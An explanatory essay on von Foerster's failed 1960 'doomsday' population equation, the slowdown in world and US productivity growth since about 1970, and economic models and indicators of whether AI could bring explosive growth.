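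Heinz von Foerster published the forecast in *Science* in 1960 with two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. The three thought people might be an exception, because people can communicate and work together. Cooperation could turn many contests between individuals into a single contest between humanity and nature, and a larger team might do better at it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

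population growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is population, and a and k are constants. An equation of this kind produces a hyperbola,

N = K / (t* − year)^k

where t* is the singularity date, which they called "doomsday", and K sets the overall level. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years and got 0.99 for k, 179 billion for K and 2026.87 for t*, which falls in the middle of November 2026. Since k is so close to 1, population in billions is roughly 179 divided by the number of years left.

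The predicted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin assumes that growth keeps following the equation, and covers only the uncertainty in estimating the date from the 24 population estimates. Even if the date is 2032, the latest in that range, the equation gives more than 30 billion people today. The actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

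The equation held up for longer than you might expect. The dates and actual populations in this table come from Hart (2026), in *News just in*:

| Year | Years left | Population from the equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 221 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1926 | 100 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1974 | 52 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 2022 | 4 | about 40 billion | 8 billion |

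A 1987 follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", appears in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was slightly ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the equation's publication and its doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy in about 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break to around 2000.

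The growth rate had departed from the equation well before that. Under the equation, the growth rate should be 0.99 divided by the number of years left. That gives 1.7% for 1968, when the actual rate peaked at 2.1%, and 2.4% for 1985, when the actual rate was only about 1.8%. Population stayed near the curve into the 1990s because it had started above it. Someone who checked only the total population in 1990 would have concluded that the equation still worked, 22 years after the growth rate peaked.

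Under the equation, each doubling of population should also take about half as long as the one before. Population took 121 years to grow from one to two billion and 48 years to grow from two to four billion. It should then have reached eight billion in about 24 years, but it took another 48.

Changing the date at which a hyperbola goes to infinity can usually make it fit the data again. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a date near 2100, with k at 1.17, also fits reasonably well. But on that curve, population growth in 2020 is about 1.5% and rising, while the actual rate was about 1% and falling.

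### Forecast or warning?

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation doesn't, but the paper does discuss the possibility. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that people could hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. This would need a mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one suggestion.

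According to Hart, the birth rate has since halved, from 32 births a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and women have 2.2 children on average instead of five. World fertility had probably fallen below the level needed to replace each generation by 2026, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported when von Foerster's paper came out that he did not really believe the date and was using it to argue for birth control. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster in person, gives a similar account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. On this reading, the larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. Rocha says Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in *Science* fairly describes the equation's originality,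 early success and final failure, but misses the joke.

The 1960 paper supports Rocha, so it would be unfair to list von Foerster among the people who expected a singularity. But the curve's failure still matters for people who use such curves to forecast. The curve fitted two thousand years of population figures with a typical error of about 7%, and nothing in those figures suggested that the growth rate would peak eight years after publication.

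### Growth has stayed below its peak

World output also stopped accelerating. Between 1950 and 1970 it grew about 4.8% a year, doubling in just under 15 years. Since then it has taken about 20 years to double. It is now roughly six or seven times as large as in 1970, which is more than two and a half doublings, all slower than the one before 1970.

The slowdown is a problem for any model in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Starting from the pace of 1950–1970, Roodman's exponent of 0.55 implies that an economy this large should be growing by about 13% a year, and even an exponent of 0.1 implies nearly 6%. Actual growth is about 3%. Growth in the 1950s and 1960s was unusually fast because of rebuilding after the Second World War, so some slowing afterwards was to be expected. But bad luck is a poor explanation for growth failing to regain its old pace while the economy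 grew more than sixfold.

Scott Alexander uses the same evidence to argue that the singularity "got cancelled" in about 1960. He plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020, both on logarithmic scales. The points run close to a straight line towards the early twenty-first century, then stop falling. One reader objected that the choice of 2020 exaggerates the break, because measuring from 2050 or 2100 would bring the last few points much closer to the line. This is a good objection to the graph, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of year. Paul Christiano's version plots doubling time against the size of the economy, which requires no end date, and it has the same break.

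Alexander also claims that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England could have predicted the same date in the early twenty-first century. This overstates how steady the trend was, since AI Impacts got dates ranging from 1700 to about 2100 by extending different parts of De Long's series.

He attributes the break to population, which drives growth in his account much as it does in Kremer's model. After the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but they couldn't invent things. Once families became smaller, richer societies no longer produced more researchers automatically, though they could send a larger share of their people to university.

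The timing and size of the slowdown fit this explanation fairly well. World growth fell from about 4.8% a year in 1950–1970 to 3.7% after 2000, a drop of 1.1 percentage points. Population growth fell by about the same amount, from its peak of 2.1% to about 1% by 2020. Slower population growth could therefore account arithmetically for nearly all of the fall, before counting any effect on the supply of ideas. Output per person has grown almost as fast as it did in the 1950s and 1960s, helped by poorer countries catching up.

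### The slowdown in productivity

The Great Stagnation is a different slowdown, in the productivity of rich countries. Jason Crawford, in Roots of Progress, cites the economist Robert Gordon's figures for the United States. Output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 1.62% from 1970 to 2014, so its doubling time rose from 25 years to 43. Economists use growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour and capital, as a rough measure of technological progress. In Gordon's figures, it fell from 1.89% a year to around 0.5%, apart from a faster decade between 1994 and 2004.

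Growth in US income per head looks much steadier, at about 2% a year since 1870. It held up better than growth in output per hour partly because more women took paid work, which raises output per person without making an hour of work more productive. Gordon thinks both this source of growth and rising education have reached their limits.

Crawford doubted the slowdown at first because he knew how much progress there had been in recent decades, but a survey of the evidence changed his mind. Official figures leave out much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. However, estimates put that value at no more than a tenth of what would make up for the lost growth, and earlier figures also left out a great deal, including free radio broadcasts and the lives that penicillin saved. Energy use per person in the United States rose for more than a century and then levelled off in about 1970,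 and free websites can't explain that change. Better efficiency explains part of it, though efficiency had also been improving before 1970.

Crawford also compares 1975–2025 with 1875–1925. The recent period had the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, while the earlier one had the telephone, radio, electric power, cars, aircraft, synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory of disease. This comparison is open to the same doubts as any list of milestones, but it is unusual in that the earlier period has the richer list. A bias towards recent events would tend to favour the later period.

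### A pause or an end?

Tyler Cowen, who named the Great Stagnation, predicted around the time of his 2011 book that it would end within twenty years, according to Roots of Progress. The investor Peter Thiel blames a culture that has become hostile to risk and technology, so he thinks people could choose to end the stagnation. Gordon doesn't expect living standards ever again to improve as much as they did before 1970.

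These forecasts assume different causes, and the lengths of earlier slow periods can't show which assumption is right. The stagnation could last as long as the culture Thiel blames for it, if he is right. If Gordon is right, the fast growth before 1970 was unusual, and there is no reason to expect it to return.

De Long's series contains one earlier slow period for comparison, from 820 BCE to about 1040. The two doublings in that period took about 1,860 years together, and growth then sped up again.

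The present slow period has lasted about 56 years so far, making it far shorter than the earlier one in years. Measured in doublings, it is already longer, at more than two and a half. Someone who believes that slow periods shrink could therefore call this one brief or overdue to end, depending on the unit. The comparison also relies on weak population figures for year 1, so it is weak evidence either way.

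The better argument that the slowdown is only a pause is based on its cause. Growth may have stopped accelerating because more output no longer led to more people. If so, it could accelerate again if output produced something else that has ideas. Davidson makes this argument in detail. The feedback loop between people and ideas broke in the richest economies in about 1880, and growth there settled at a roughly constant rate. World growth kept accelerating for several decades as population boomed elsewhere and other countries industrialised.

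The number of researchers in the leading economies has grown exponentially for about 80 years, but income per head has grown only at a constant rate because ideas keep getting harder to find. Davidson therefore expects growth to slow as population growth slows and it becomes harder to add researchers. On this account, the stagnation would not end by itself.

*Falling birth rates did not reduce total output in historical data* (Nordqvist, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It links lower birth rates over the past seven decades to faster growth in wages and in output per working-age adult, and finds no statistically significant fall in total output. Investment and labour-saving technology may have made up for some of the missing workers.

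This is good evidence that a country can have fewer children without becoming poorer. It is weaker evidence about whether a smaller world population could produce as many new ideas. A country with a low birth rate can still use inventions from everywhere else, so its own growth would show little of the effect of having fewer people to invent things.

### AI workers in place of people

AI could restore the loop if it can do research. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Alexander also thinks AI would let money be turned into researchers again, so he doesn't consider the cancellation permanent. He and Davidson agree on why acceleration stopped, so the same theory supports both the view that the old pattern is over and the view that it could resume.

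More AI researchers do not guarantee faster growth, since the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the number of researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out which effect is larger. They call growth "explosive" when its rate keeps rising, whereas Davidson earlier set the threshold at 30% a year.

An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. Suppose that each time AI software doubles in quality, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers will then finish it in 75% of the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that just under 7, and all of them together fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as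 much research as the last, it will take 25% longer, and progress will slow.

In the paper, two kinds of feedback can overcome these diminishing returns. Technological feedback works between fields, as when better software speeds up research on chips and better chips speed up research on software. Economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. In the slow version of the example, suppose the gains from each doubling also pay for 1.3 times as many computers. Neither kind of feedback would be enough alone, but together they provide 2.6 times as many researchers to do 2.5 times as much work, so each doubling is about 4% shorter than the last.

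*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition more plainly. Growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. In the paper's simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI can't yet do won't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

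The simulation assumes that companies fully automate software research, so it can't show whether or when they will. Its singularity, like the others in this literature, is a property of the model. But it does show that growth could begin to accelerate before AI replaced most workers.

An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), reached a similar conclusion from standard growth models, which consistently predict explosive growth when AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. The review also considers objections, including that governments might restrict AI enough to prevent this growth.

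### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked what would be visible in economic statistics if such an acceleration were approaching. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, and starts from a standard equation for growth:

output growth = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

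Effective capital measures both the amount of equipment and its quality. Suppose it grows by 10% a year while the number of workers stays the same. Output then grows by 4% a year if capital's share is 40%, or 8% if it is 80%. Higher output allows more investment in capital, which raises growth further.

Capital's share will rise like this only if computers can easily replace workers. If computers mainly complement workers, the scarcity of workers will limit growth however cheap computing becomes. In Nordhaus's simulation, where computers replace workers fairly easily and improve by 10% a year, growth rises slowly for decades and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

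Nordhaus turned this theory into six tests on American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The table gives its results for 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not included |
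| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not included |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not included |

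Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive results to estimate when a singularity would come. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, which would take it to 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about that point. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford group sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of its indicators are neutral, including growth in output and in two measures of productivity. Four give mild evidence of transformation and two give strong evidence. Interest rates have moved from neutral to mild since an earlier version by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, as you would expect if people had begun to anticipate higher incomes, but rates rise for many other reasons.

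The two strong results are less impressive than they sound. The group compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a trend that has been rising for decades can count as strong evidence without speeding up, as both of these did. They also measure the same two things that Nordhaus found rising in 2017.

The group dropped one of Nordhaus's negative tests because it could give the wrong result. He expected capital to grow ever faster than output. But if machines became productive enough to drive growth alone, each unit of capital might produce more, which would lower the ratio of capital to output. His remaining negative results depend mainly on productivity, which grew fastest in the 1950s.

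One writer, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Are we approaching the singularity*, accepts that the tests count against a singularity soon. Based on economic evidence of this kind alone, the writer would still put the chance of one by 2100 only somewhat below 50%.

The tests are better at ruling out a gradual acceleration than a sudden one. In Hanson's example of a new growth mode, growth is still within its normal range three years before it reaches 50% a year. National statistics arrive late, and the Stanford group averages them over a year, so they might give little warning of a change that fast.

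### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The latest American productivity figures are better than the recent average, though economists disagree about why. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who leads the Stanford group, estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) explains that a revision cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy still grew at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more.

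A rate of 2.7% is close to Gordon's average for 1920–1970. If it lasted, it would roughly undo the slowdown in output per hour and might bear out Cowen's prediction before his deadline. But the figure covers only one year, and Brynjolfsson himself wrote in the Financial Times that he would need several more periods of growth to confirm a trend, according to Fortune. Growth also seemed to have recovered in the decade after 1994, but then it slowed again.

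The cause may not be AI making people more productive. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment produced about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found an underlying productivity gain close to zero after excluding the effect of investment. Tighter immigration policy may also have raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive jobs in farming and construction.

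Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, even if nobody later finds a valuable use for it. The investment is therefore better evidence of what companies expect than of what AI has already done. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes an attempt to work out those expectations with an economic model. The five largest data centre operators spent about $380 billion in 2025, and the estimates are $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. In that model, spending on this scale makes sense if average growth rises from 2% to 7%.

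An economy growing at 7% a year would double in about ten years. If the whole world grew that fast, it would double sooner than it did in 1950–1970, when doubling took 15 years, and the long slowdown would end. But 7% is still less than a quarter of the growth rate that Davidson calls explosive. Companies can also be wrong about the future, as investors in nineteenth-century railways often were.

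World growth has not changed noticeably. It is roughly 3% a year in the mid-2020s, still below both its average since 2000 and its peak in the 1960s.

### What a forecast based on AI takes from history

If archaeologists discovered that farming began 5,000 years earlier than they had thought, Hanson would have to change his estimate of how long the farming era lasted, and Korotayev would have to refit his curve. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues would not change, because it depends on how much research AI can do, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much output the economy reinvests.

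Forecasts of this kind do use historical data, but from the last few decades. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method, which is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast companies have increased their research on them. If the algorithms have improved faster, the returns to research may be high enough for AI researchers to set off an intelligence explosion. The trend in algorithms could break too, but researchers can measure it far better than the world's population in year 1.

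Davidson relies more on the long record, and gives three reasons to think that advanced AI could drive explosive growth. The first is that growth accelerated for thousands of years while output could produce more people, so it should accelerate again if output can produce more AI workers. The second takes models that economists designed for the steady growth of the last century and lets capital replace labour, which usually produces explosive growth without using ancient history. The third is his ignorance story.

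History gives the first argument some support. Ideas have always become harder to find, and a long acceleration would be evidence that a feedback loop can overcome this. How strong the support is depends on whether growth was accelerating before 1700, which Garfinkel and Christiano disagree about. If the Industrial Revolution was the only acceleration and had causes of its own, the long record is little evidence of what a new feedback loop would do.

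None of the three uses the length of past slow periods. If AI ends the current slow period in 2035, the date will depend on when researchers made AI capable enough, and the farming era being shorter than the hunting era would not have sped up their work. Expecting AI to accelerate growth therefore gives no reason to use the shrinking gaps to predict when the acceleration will come.
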